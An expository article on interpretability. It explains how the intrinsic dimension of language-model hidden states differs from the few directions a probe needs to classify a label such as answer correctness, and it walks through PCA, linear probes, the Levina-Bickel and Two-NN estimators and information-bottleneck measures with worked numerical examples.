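# Intrinsic and discriminative dimension in neural representations: why a classifier may use far fewer directions than the data span

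## Two ways to count the dimensions of a hidden state

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them in stages to produce an output. The lists vary from one input to the next, and their intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which they vary. A second count is the number of directions of variation needed to sort the lists into classes, such as those from correct answers and those from incorrect ones. In language models, the second count can be much smaller than the first. The difference matters to people who build detectors on a model's internal numbers or want to identify where those numbers encode a piece of information.

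### Hidden states, directions and subspaces

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. A series of layers then updates these vectors, one layer after another. The network's vector for an input at a given layer is called a hidden state, and the number of entries in it is the ambient dimension. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, each token has a hidden state of 768 numbers at each of 12 layers.

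Almost all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer "hidden state" usually means the residual stream at one token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) define the residual stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. If the starting vector is (1, 0) and two layers add (0, 2) and (3, −1), the residual stream is then (4, 1). Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

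A hidden state with two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and one with three is a point in a room. A direction is an arrow of length 1 in that space. To find how far a hidden state lies along a direction, we multiply their matching numbers and add the results. For example, the state (4, 1) lies 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.2 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The same arithmetic works in 768 dimensions. A subspace is the set of all points we can reach by combining a few directions. The floor of a room is a two-dimensional subspace because we can reach any point on it by moving some distance north and some distance east.

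Researchers talk about directions more than single coordinates because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the network's weights to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. The 768 coordinates of GPT-2 therefore have no special status, and a property such as "this text is in French" may well lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of them. The idea that networks encode properties as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for many such directions and lets different layers place different information in separate subspaces.

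### Class means, covariance and principal components

To introduce the statistics, suppose a tiny model has hidden states of three numbers each, and someone records the states for six answers.

| Answer | Length | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| correct | short | (−3, −3, 1) |
| correct | medium | (0, 0, 1) |
| correct | long | (3, 3, 1) |
| incorrect | short | (−3, −3, −1) |
| incorrect | medium | (0, 0, −1) |
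| incorrect | long | (3, 3, −1) |

The class mean is the average hidden state of a class. It is (0, 0, 1) for the correct answers and (0, 0, −1) for the incorrect ones. The two classes spread out in the same way around their means, so they differ only by a mean shift.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It is 6 for each of the first two coordinates and 1 for the third. Covariance measures how much two coordinates rise and fall together, and is the average product of their deviations from their means. The first two coordinates both follow the length of the answer, and their covariance is 6. The first and the third have a covariance of 0, because correct answers are neither longer nor shorter than incorrect ones.

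Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data have the greatest variance, then the direction at right angles to it with the greatest remaining variance, and so on. In this example, the first direction is an equal mixture of the first two coordinates, with a variance of 12. The next is the third coordinate, with a variance of 1, and no variance remains after that. The six points therefore lie on a plane in three-dimensional space, and their linear span dimension, the number of these directions with nonzero variance, is 2. In practice, analysts usually keep only enough directions to account for most of the variance. With a cut-off of 90 percent, the count here would fall to 1, and PCA would drop the only direction that separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

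*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of PCA on hidden states back to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied it to a small recurrent network to follow how its state moved from word to word. Intrinsic dimension differs from linear span dimension because it allows for curves. A runner on a circular track moves in two straight directions, north–south and east–west, but a single number, the distance along the track from the starting line, gives the runner's position, so the intrinsic dimension is one. Estimators of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring points to estimate this count.

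### Probes and how to test them

Unlike PCA, a probe uses labels. It is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label, while the network itself stays unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. For the six answers above, the weights (0, 0, 1) and a threshold of 0 classify every case correctly. One quick way to get good weights is to subtract one class mean from the other, which here gives (0, 0, 2) and the same classifications. According to Barez and colleagues, probes were popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to find out whether a layer's hidden states held information such as the grammatical category of a word or the length of a sentence.

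A probe's success on its own training examples proves very little. With 768 weights and 500 examples, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, even the results of 500 coin tosses. Researchers therefore hold out some examples, train the probe on the rest, and score it on the held-out ones. A probe trained on coin tosses would get about half of those right.

The usual score for a probe is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. Suppose a probe gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect answers scores of 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and the correct answer scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

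### The gap

Visitors to a fairground differ in height, weight, age, dress and mood, so describing them fully takes many numbers. The attendant who decides which of them may go on a ride needs only one number, their height, and can check it against a bar fixed to a post.

Sentences differ in topic, length, tone and grammar, and hidden states reflect all of these differences. Yet a probe for whether an answer is correct may need only a few directions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drew this distinction in its current form, in a study of how eleven language models represent the correctness of an answer. The study estimated an intrinsic dimension of 8 to 12 at the layer where probes worked best, while classification worked best with 2 to 8 directions.

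The larger figure comes from distances between neighbouring hidden states and uses no labels. Cho and colleagues obtained the smaller one, which they call the discriminative dimension, using partial least squares (PLS), a method that builds directions from the covariance between hidden states and labels. The difference between the two figures is unsurprising, since even the six answers in the table have a linear span dimension of 2, while one direction is enough to sort them. It is much less clear what we can conclude about the model from the smaller figure.

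### Three questions

People can mean at least three things when they ask how many dimensions a property takes up in a hidden state.

A researcher may want to know how many directions are enough to classify the data. Testing a probe on held-out data measures this directly. If the probe scores as well with three directions as with 768, three are enough for that dataset and that kind of probe.

They may want to count the directions that carry information about the label, which form a larger set. A visitor's weight, shoe size and age all help to predict whether they reach the bar. Without the bar, the attendant could still sort most of the queue correctly using scales.

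A researcher may instead want to know how many directions the model itself uses. The causal rank of a property is the number of directions one must change in order to change what the model does about that property, and measuring it requires intervening on the running model. Probing alone measures whether information is available in a hidden state, and a probe can predict a property from directions the model doesn't use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this difference between availability and causal use as well established, but people have often confused the two. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a widespread belief that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, and that only more complex probes risk picking up features it doesn't.

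In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a single direction distinguished reasoning prompts from factual-recall prompts as well as a probe using all 1,024 dimensions did. When each method used its own best layer, their accuracy and AUC matched to four decimal places. The paper presents this as evidence against an encoding across several weakly correlated directions. The argument is reasonable for signals that add up, such as one from topic and another from format, because the full probe could have combined them and scored higher. But the result does not rule out duplicates, because a second direction carrying the same signal would not have changed the full probe's score.

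*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example of duplication with two coordinates. Let the label y be 0 or 1, and let the hidden state be (y, y). A probe on the first coordinate classifies perfectly, so one direction suffices. Both coordinates carry the full label, so anyone counting informative directions must decide whether to count copies. The hidden states alone don't show which coordinates the model uses, and the probe would score the same whether later layers depend on the first, the second or both.

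### What depends on the answers

Companies already use probes as monitors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as language models prompted to do the same job. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because Gemini computes its hidden states anyway. Google has since deployed probes of this kind.

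A linear detector built on 2, 8, or 100 directions always reduces to one weight per coordinate and a threshold, which makes 769 numbers for the smallest GPT-2. Using fewer directions therefore does not make the finished detector smaller. A low count can show that a linear rule is good enough and that the developer has fewer quantities to estimate from labelled examples.

Labels are often scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) consider a model that misbehaves so rarely that its developers have only 1 to 10 confirmed cases. In their tests on spam and dishonest answers, training on that few positive examples and hundreds or thousands of ordinary ones raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05, compared with training on equal numbers of each.

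The number of labels a probe needs also depends on the property. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT with conversations that other models had written. Probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving noticeably at 110 to 170 examples, while probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed 350 or more. Within any one kind of conversation, the properties were about equally easy to learn, and a typical probe made half of its eventual gain with 7 to 11 examples of that kind. The properties differed in how much training on one kind of conversation helped with the others. A high-stakes probe trained on a single kind scored an AUC of 0.98 on the remaining kinds, while an instruction-following probe scored 0.80. One plausible explanation is that instruction-following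 requires somewhat different directions in different settings. If so, a low count on one dataset would be a poor guide to how many labels a monitor needs in use.

Interpretability researchers face a further problem when they delete a direction to test whether a model depends on it, because the same information may remain in other directions. In Jiang's two-coordinate example, deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe on the second coordinate is perfect. Jiang found the same thing in trained networks, including a small transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested. Deleting the probe's direction reduced the accuracy of models on this task by close to a third, yet a new probe on the transformer's altered hidden states still recovered the depth perfectly. The drop in accuracy showed that the models were sensitive to the direction, but not that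 they had lost the information. A developer who deleted the direction to remove a property from a model would have left the property in place.

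## Intrinsic dimension and how it is estimated

Cho and colleagues obtained their intrinsic dimension of 8 to 12 with the 2004 Levina-Bickel estimator. The estimator's result depends heavily on how many points there are, how noisy they are and how large a neighbourhood the analyst treats as local.

### One curve, three dimensions

A single curve can have very different ambient, linear span and intrinsic dimensions. Let t be an angle, and let a point have the coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 50t and sin 50t. These 100 coordinates can be placed in a 768-dimensional GPT-2 hidden state, with the other 668 set to zero. As t runs through a full turn, the point traces a closed loop. The 100 coordinates have the same variance and no two of them covary, so PCA needs 90 directions to account for 90 percent of the variance and 100 to account for all of it. The curve therefore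 has an ambient dimension of 768 and a linear span dimension of 100, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because t alone determines the point's position.

Hidden states show a similar gap. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) recorded the final-layer states of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on reasoning problems in law, science, code and mathematics. It took between 235 and 501 principal components to account for 95 percent of the variance, depending on the model and the subject, but the Levina-Bickel estimate was only about 20 to 25 in all cases.

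Intrinsic dimension can be formally defined without coordinates. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) uses the pointwise dimension, which is based on the share of the data that falls inside a ball around a point. It is the limit of the logarithm of that share divided by the logarithm of the ball's radius, as the radius goes to zero. Halving a small radius halves the share on a curve, giving a dimension of 1, and quarters it on a surface, giving a dimension of 2.

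Research on fine-tuning uses "intrinsic dimension" differently, to mean the number of trainable parameters needed to adapt a model to a new task.

### Counting neighbours

The Levina-Bickel estimator applies the same idea to a finite sample. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a flat surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d, or 1,024 when d is 10.

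We could count neighbours within two radii and solve for d. If 5 points lie within a distance of 1 and 20 within a distance of 2, the count has grown fourfold, so d is 2. Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel's method makes fuller use of the distances. Choose a number of neighbours k, and write Tₖ for the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. Of the neighbours closer than Tₖ, a share of about (r/Tₖ)ᵈ lies within a smaller distance r. If T is the distance to one of these neighbours, picked at random, it follows that log(Tₖ/T) exceeds any positive value s with probability e⁻ᵈˢ. A quantity with that distribution has an average of 1/d. So we average the logarithms over the k − 1 nearer neighbours and take the reciprocal:

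d = (k − 1) ÷ [log(Tₖ/T₁) + log(Tₖ/T₂) + … + log(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)]

Here are two points with five neighbours each.

| Point | Distances to neighbours | Average logarithm | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.815 | 1.2 |
| B | 4.0, 4.3, 4.6, 4.8, 5.0 | 0.125 | 8.0 |

Point A's neighbours lie at steadily increasing distances, as they might along a line, while point B's neighbours are all almost equally far away. Distances like point B's are typical of high-dimensional data, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface.

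To get one figure for a dataset, the analyst averages over points. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) describes two ways to do this. Averaging the estimates for A and B gives 4.6. Averaging their logarithms first and then taking the reciprocal gives 2.1. The two methods differ less on real data, where the points resemble one another more than A and B do. Cho and colleagues averaged the estimates over all points and over k from 5 to 20. With so few neighbours, the reciprocal of an average overestimates the dimension, by about 12 percent over this range of k under ideal conditions.

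A typical neighbour lies at 88 percent of the distance Tₖ in 8 dimensions, 92 percent in 12 and 99 percent in 100. The percentage changes less with each added dimension, so a slight distortion of the distances can change a high estimate by a lot.

### Two-NN and the participation ratio

Two-NN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. For each point, it divides the distance to the second neighbour by the distance to the first and takes the logarithm. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a compact form of the estimate, which is the number of points divided by the sum of these logarithms. Three points with ratios of 1.05, 1.1 and 1.2 give an estimate of 9.2. Schulte and Rügamer point out that this is the Levina-Bickel method with k set to 2. Two-NN assumes an even spread of points only as far as the second neighbour,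 so curvature and uneven density affect it less than with a larger k, but noise at short distances affects it more. Many studies of language models use a generalisation called GRIDE, which compares more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th.

The participation ratio does not use neighbours. It is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of their squares. For the six answers in the earlier example, with variances of 12 and 1, it is 13² ÷ (12² + 1²), or 1.17. The minor direction adds only a little to the count, and how much it should add is a matter of choice. A related measure based on entropy gives 1.31 for the same variances. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, use the participation ratio as a compromise and acknowledge that no principle favours it over other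 measures.

The winding curve has a participation ratio of 100 because its 100 directions have equal variance. The ratio therefore measures the dimension of the linear span. Papers name these quantities differently, so readers need to check which one is meant. For example, *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (Kim, 2026) uses "intrinsic" for a count of principal components.

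### What throws the estimates off

Small samples usually make the estimate too low. Suppose 1,000 points evenly fill a ball in 10 dimensions. The central point's nearest neighbour lies about halfway to the edge, and its twentieth lies about two-thirds of the way. For most points, a neighbourhood this large reaches into regions where the data thin out, so the neighbour count grows more slowly with distance, which lowers the estimate. Gulati and colleagues cite a 1992 warning that, with realistic amounts of data, estimates from such methods tend to level off at about 6 or 7 dimensions.

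Tests on artificial data confirm that the error grows with the dimension. When Schulte and Rügamer applied Levina-Bickel and Two-NN to surfaces of known dimension, both methods underestimated it by more as it rose. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) reports that Levina-Bickel also gave estimates well below 100 for 15,000 points drawn from a 100-dimensional Gaussian.

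Cho and colleagues trained their probes on 640 to 1,280 examples per dataset. If they estimated dimension from a similar number of examples, their estimate of 8 to 12 is probably too low. But levelling-off cannot fully explain the low estimate, because the same method gave much higher figures in earlier layers of the same models.

Noise has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. Suppose we record the position of the runner on the circular track with a satellite receiver accurate to three metres. Over a hundred metres the recorded points follow a curve, but within any one metre they scatter in all directions, so an estimator that uses close neighbours would give a dimension of 2 or more. Gulati and colleagues tested this by passing a small number of hidden variables through a fixed neural network to generate 16,384 points with 500 coordinates each, then adding random noise to every coordinate.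 Levina-Bickel and Two-NN both recovered the number of hidden variables before the noise was added, but afterwards their estimates rose towards 500. Gulati and colleagues' own method, which counts only what two noisy measurements of the same thing share, stayed accurate.

Hidden states have essentially no measurement error, since the same text produces essentially the same numbers every time. But small variations in many directions, such as those caused by incidental details of wording, can inflate an estimate just as measurement error would. Researchers often describe their estimates as lower bounds because small samples bias them downward, but that description is unsafe when the data may contain noise.

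The analyst must also choose a neighbourhood size. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) explain that noise dominates in very small neighbourhoods and curvature distorts the result in large ones. On the winding curve, a neighbourhood that spans several of the fastest waves no longer resembles a line, so the estimate rises above 1. The usual remedy is to try many sizes and look for a range where the estimate is stable. The sizes chosen this way vary. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes a setting of 16 for one model and settings of 1 and 2 for different layers of the speech model WavLM. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) instead treats neighbourhood size as a spatial scale and reports how the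 estimate changes with it.

Changing the effective scale can reverse a comparison. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, estimated the dimension of hidden states at nouns and at prepositions in Qwen3-8B, with 10,000 samples of each. The estimate was much higher for nouns in nearly every layer, but the samples contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 different words of each type and 400 examples of each word, the estimate was higher for prepositions.

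The reversal happens because hidden states for the same word cluster together. The estimator compared each state with its 64th and 128th neighbours. In the first comparison, each preposition appeared about 230 times on average, so a typical state's neighbours were the same preposition in other sentences, and the estimate reflected how much one word's hidden state varies with context. Each noun appeared about four times, so a state's neighbours were mostly other nouns, and the estimate reflected how words differ from one another. With N samples and a neighbourhood of k, neighbours begin to shift from the same word to different words when the sample contains N/k different words, or 78 in this case. Osman and colleagues confirmed the formula for neighbourhoods from 16 to 512.

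### From layer to layer

Researchers have plotted intrinsic dimension against depth in neural networks since at least 2019, when Ansuini and colleagues studied image classifiers. They found that the estimated dimension rose over the early layers and then fell towards the output. Networks with a lower dimension in their last hidden layer also tended to classify new images more accurately.

In the eleven-model study, the estimated intrinsic dimension fell from 20–55 in early layers to 8–12 at the layer where probes worked best. Cho and colleagues pooled the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions chosen to elicit common misconceptions. Their figures for the GPT-2 family are below, with probe AUC in brackets.

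| Depth | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.3 (0.63) | 32.1 (0.61) | 41.2 (0.60) |
| 25% | 18.7 (0.65) | 24.6 (0.65) | 28.9 (0.66) |
| 50% | 14.2 (0.70) | 18.3 (0.69) | 21.4 (0.72) |
| 75% | 11.5 (0.67) | 12.1 (0.74) | 14.7 (0.77) |
| 100% | 8.9 (0.77) | 8.3 (0.80) | 11.8 (0.81) |

The fall is less regular elsewhere. Cho and colleagues call it monotonic in one passage, but in another they describe an earlier peak at 10 to 20 percent of the depth. Mistral-7B does not follow the pattern at all. Its estimate was 25 at layer 25 and rose above 80 in the last few of its 32 layers. Probes worked best at layer 23, before this expansion, and Cho and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its states out again to prepare for choosing the next word. But an estimate of 25 only two layers after the best layer fits poorly with a range of 8 to 12.

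Cheng and colleagues found a different shape, in which the estimate rises to a pronounced peak. They took five models of about 7 billion parameters, fed them 20-token extracts from books, web documents and Wikipedia, and applied GRIDE to the hidden state of the last token. Every model showed the peak. It began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20 of 32, except in OPT, where it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Even at the peak, the estimated dimension was in the tens, compared with an ambient dimension of 4,096. When the researchers shuffled the words of the extracts, the estimate stayed low in all layers, and an untrained model showed no peak. This suggests that the estimate responds to how a trained model processes meaningful text, even if it is an imperfect measure of dimension.

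Later studies found more evidence for a hump, as well as some exceptions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports a middle-layer peak in all six of the models it examined. Joshi and colleagues gave 28 models multiple-choice questions and measured the residual stream separately from the output of each layer's feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector on its own. The feed-forward outputs showed a clear hump, and on one set of science questions the sharpest gain in accuracy always came after the peak. The residual stream, where Cho and colleagues took their measurements, changed more smoothly. Kim counted principal components inside the feed-forward parts of 58 models and found more in the middle third of the layers than at the two ends in 76 percent of cases. Mistral-7B was again among the exceptions, although it showed a middle peak in Cheng and colleagues'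 experiments.

The middle-layer rise in intrinsic dimension that Cheng and colleagues found can become a dip on reasoning tasks. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected hidden states at successive steps while models solved school mathematics problems. The Levina-Bickel estimate fell in the middle layers of a Qwen3 model, their main case study.

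These studies differ in their models, estimators and neighbourhood sizes, but differences in their texts may affect the estimates just as much. Extracts cut off at an arbitrary word end in thousands of different words, while solutions to mathematics problems repeat the same numbers and symbols many times. Given what Osman and colleagues found, this could change the estimate even if the models processed both kinds of text the same way.

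Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection to any profile in which estimated dimension rises across layers. Nearly every operation in a neural network is Lipschitz, meaning it can stretch the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. Such a map can flatten a surface into a curve but cannot spread a curve into a surface. They prove that the true dimension therefore cannot increase from one layer to the next, so a rising profile cannot be an accurate measure of it. Yet in their experiments, estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B all rose in the early layers.

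In a language model, a layer computes the last token's new state from the states of all the tokens up to that point. The theorem applies to those states taken together, so the last token's state can still gain dimensions from the others. A model can also receive only finitely many texts of a given length, and a finite set of points has dimension zero under the formal definition. The published estimates must therefore be measuring something other than the limit in that definition.

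A ribbon a metre long and a thousandth of a millimetre wide is a surface, but any practical measurement will give it a dimension of 1. If we stretch it sideways until it is a metre wide, the measurement will give 2. Similarly, an estimate from neighbouring points counts the directions in which the data vary appreciably at the distance between neighbours. On this reading, a rise in the estimate means that the network has amplified variation that was previously too small to register, and the fall in Cho and colleagues' models means that some variation has shrunk relative to the rest. Both can be real changes in a network even if the dimension in the strict sense stays the same.

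### Dimension and the readability of a label

Across the layers and models in the eleven-model study, a lower estimated dimension was associated with a higher probe AUC. The correlation was −0.43, so a linear relationship with dimension accounts for 18 percent of the variation in AUC. Much of this modest correlation may be due to depth. In the GPT-2 family, dimension falls and AUC mostly rises from the first layer to the last, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. In the smallest model, however, both fell between 50 and 75 percent of the depth.

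Any such link would also be limited, because the estimator uses no labels. Shuffling the labels "correct" and "incorrect" among the answers would leave every estimate unchanged but lower the AUC of a newly trained probe to about 0.5. One property can be easy to read from the hidden states and another impossible, yet the estimate is the same for both. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that at the depths where the dimension dipped, probes became better at identifying the abstract pattern behind a sequence of words, such as ABBA, and worse at identifying the word itself.

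A lower dimension is not always a good sign. In Cheng and colleagues' models, probes for grammar and meaning began to do reasonably well around the peak in dimension, and the estimates grew during training. Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, found the reverse when they trained models for particular tasks. Drops in the average local dimension tended to come before gains in performance. Joshi and colleagues found that, within the Llama family, lower final-layer dimension went with higher accuracy in the models' own answers, but the strength of this relationship varied widely between datasets. The relationship disappeared when they considered only models that beat the baseline.

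Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) made the most direct use of intrinsic dimension to judge whether text generated by language models is true. Their method estimates the dimension around each answer's hidden state from the distances to its neighbours. They found that false answers lay in higher-dimensional regions than correct ones, so a high estimate suggests that an answer is false.

Cho and colleagues re-implemented this detector with 20 neighbours and tried it on nine of their models. The AUC was between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than guessing, even though they chose for each model whichever direction, high or low, gave the better score. Another local-dimension score in the same paper reached 0.55 to 0.59 on three models. These results do not refute the original finding, because Yin and colleagues studied answers that the models had produced themselves, whereas Cho and colleagues used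 answers supplied with TruthfulQA. A model may process its own mistakes differently from someone else's.

A detector based on local dimension can still fail where a linear probe succeeds. Suppose that correct and incorrect answers differ only by a mean shift and lie well apart. The distances between neighbours are then the same in both classes, and so is the local dimension. The detector would score 0.5, while the probe could separate the classes perfectly.

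## What the dimension of a classification task could mean

The dimension of a classification task must depend on the labels as well as the hidden states. It has at least four reasonable definitions, which can give values as far apart as 1 and 1,000 for the same data and labels. Four artificial datasets, each with two classes, show how these definitions differ.

| Dataset | Hidden states | Classes |
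|---|---|---|
| Shifted clouds | Two round clouds in 1,000 dimensions | One cloud each, with equal spread and centres 2 units apart |
| Nested clouds | Two round clouds in 1,000 dimensions | One cloud each, with the same centre but 10 percent more spread in the second |
| Quartered circle | A circle in a plane | The label alternates from one quadrant to the next |
| Uneven circle | A circle in a plane | The label alternates over arcs of 30, 60, 90 and 180 degrees |

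The clouds are Gaussian, so the points follow a bell curve along every direction. The standard deviation is 1, except in the wider of the nested clouds, where it is 1.1. The circles have a radius of 1, and the points lie evenly around them.

### The directions a linear classifier depends on

A linear classifier for K classes has one list of weights per class. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

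Adding the same amount to the scores of all K classes doesn't change the classifier's choice, so we can subtract the first class's score from every score. This leaves K − 1 differences, and each depends on the hidden state along one direction, given by that class's weights minus the first class's. If the hidden state moves at right angles to all of these directions, no difference changes, so the classifier's choice stays the same. The readout dimension, the number of directions the classifier depends on, is therefore at most K − 1. The same limit applies to classifiers that use softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences.

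A two-class linear probe depends on exactly one direction, the difference between its two weight vectors, unless those vectors are identical and the probe ignores the hidden state. In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes with more classes on twenty-one language models to find where in a long prompt the answer to a question lay. One task had 11 possible positions and the other had 7, so the probes depend on at most 10 and 6 directions, however the models represent position.

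The number of directions needed can be lower than K − 1. Sorting the six answers in the earlier example into short, medium and long takes only one direction, because the three class means lie on a line. The K − 1 limit assumes that the classifier chooses a single class. Three separate yes-or-no probes, such as for French, sarcasm and legal language, can depend on three directions.

Fisher's discriminant analysis, from the 1930s, has the same limit for a different reason. It finds the directions along which the class means differ most, relative to the spread within classes. Two means lie on a line and three lie on a plane, so the means of G classes differ along at most G − 1 directions. Wang and Wang (2026) explain in *Multi-Group Quadratic Discriminant Analysis via Projection* that the resulting classifier is the best possible if the classes are Gaussian and have the same covariance.

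All four test datasets have a readout dimension of 1, but linear probes perform very differently on them. On the shifted clouds, the best linear probe has an AUC of 0.92, the highest any classifier can reach. On the nested clouds and the quartered circle, every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5, because its scores are spread symmetrically around the same centre in both classes. On the uneven circle, a probe that cuts off the 90-degree arc is right 92 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for always choosing the more common class.

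Cho and colleagues sorted answers into correct and incorrect, so any linear probe for their label depends on one direction. Their figure of 2 to 8 instead counts PLS components, a fifth quantity beyond the four defined here.

### Class probabilities as a summary

Suppose we can summarise the hidden state in any way, including nonlinearly, and we count the numbers in the summary. One good summary is the list of class probabilities, the chance that an example with this hidden state belongs to each class. With K classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so K − 1 of them determine the last. For a two-class label, the summary is a single number, p.

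This summary keeps all the information the hidden state has about the label. Suppose p is the probability that an answer is correct given its hidden state. If p is 0.7 for several hidden states, then an answer with any of them has a 70 percent chance of being correct, and knowing which one it has doesn't change that chance.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. A label with two equally common values has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the hidden state always makes one of the two values 90 percent likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Gulati and colleagues give the general formula, which compares the label's probabilities given each hidden state with its overall probabilities and averages the result. The hidden state affects this formula only through the class probabilities. With two classes, the single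 probability p therefore has as much mutual information with the label as all 768 or 4,096 coordinates do.

In each test dataset, one number is enough to determine p. For the shifted clouds, p depends on the position along the line between the centres. For the nested clouds, it depends on the distance from the common centre. On the circle, p is 0 or 1, depending on which arc the point lies on.

The count can be this low because we don't limit the calculation that produces the summary. Finding the distance from the centre of the nested clouds, for example, takes all 1,000 coordinates. Without a limit, we don't even need K − 1 numbers. We can combine probabilities of 0.25 and 0.61 into the single number 0.2651 by alternating their digits, and then recover both from it. So the count measures how many numbers we need to report a hidden state's information about the label, not how many directions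 in the hidden state that information comes from.

### Squeezing the hidden state through a bottleneck

Gulati and colleagues developed a way to measure such a count from data. They start with pairs of observations, X and Y, and try to predict Y from X. One neural network, an encoder, reduces X to k numbers, and another reduces Y to k numbers. The task-relevant dimension is the smallest k at which the two sets of numbers have as much mutual information as X and Y. The k numbers form an information bottleneck because any information X contains about Y has to pass through them.

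To estimate mutual information, the method also needs a critic, which scores any pairing of an x with a y. The critic is trained on batches of, for example, 128 true pairs to score each x higher with its own partner than with the other 127. If X and Y share a lot of information, partners are easy to pick out. A formula converts the scores into an estimate in bits, which can't exceed 7 for a batch of 128, because choosing one item out of 128 takes 7 bits.

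In many existing systems the critic is separable, which means that it multiplies the two summaries number by number and adds the products. Gulati and colleagues show that such critics make the dimension look too high. Take two bell-curve variables, u and v, with a correlation of 0.8. Each is a single number, so the right answer is 1. Apart from a constant, the best possible score for a pair is

2.22uv − 0.89u² − 0.89v²

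A separable critic that summarizes each variable with one number can compute the first term of the score 2.22uv − 0.89u² − 0.89v², but not the whole score, which can't be written as a single product of a function of u and a function of v. Three numbers each are enough. Multiplying the summaries (2.22u, −0.89u², 1) and (v, 1, −0.89v²) entry by entry and adding the results gives exactly the right score. In practice, two numbers each do almost as well, because summaries that map each variable to a point on a circle come within about 0.04 bits of the true mutual information.

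A hybrid critic fixes this by using a small neural network to compute the score from both summaries. The summaries then only have to contain the information, since the network can combine them in whatever way the score requires.

Gulati and colleagues tested both critics on pairs of observations generated from a known number of hidden variables, much as in their noise experiment. When the hidden variables were Gaussian and four-dimensional, the estimate was 5 dimensions with the separable critic and 4 with the hybrid critic. In a harder test, each side of a pair had a single hidden variable, and the pairs formed eight clusters in a ring. The hybrid critic's effective dimension was about 1, while the separable critic's was about 7, perhaps because it had to represent the clusters piece by piece.

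Trying every bottleneck size is slow, so they also estimated the dimension from a single training run. They let each encoder output far more numbers than necessary, such as 64, and apply the participation ratio to the covariances between the two summaries. With roughly 1,000 samples, this gave the right dimension in both tests. The method also worked on videos of pendulums, where X was two consecutive frames and Y was the next two. The estimate was about 2 for a single pendulum, whose motion depends on its angle and speed, and about 4 for a double pendulum.

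In all these tests Y is a rich observation, so the dimension can be 2, 4 or more. When Y is one of K class labels, the bottleneck dimension can't exceed K − 1, because an encoder that outputs K − 1 of the class probabilities preserves all the mutual information with the label. Even a separable critic needs at most K numbers, one score per class. For the labels "correct" and "incorrect", an accurate estimate would be 1 for any language model whose hidden states contain some information about correctness.

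### Project first, classify afterwards

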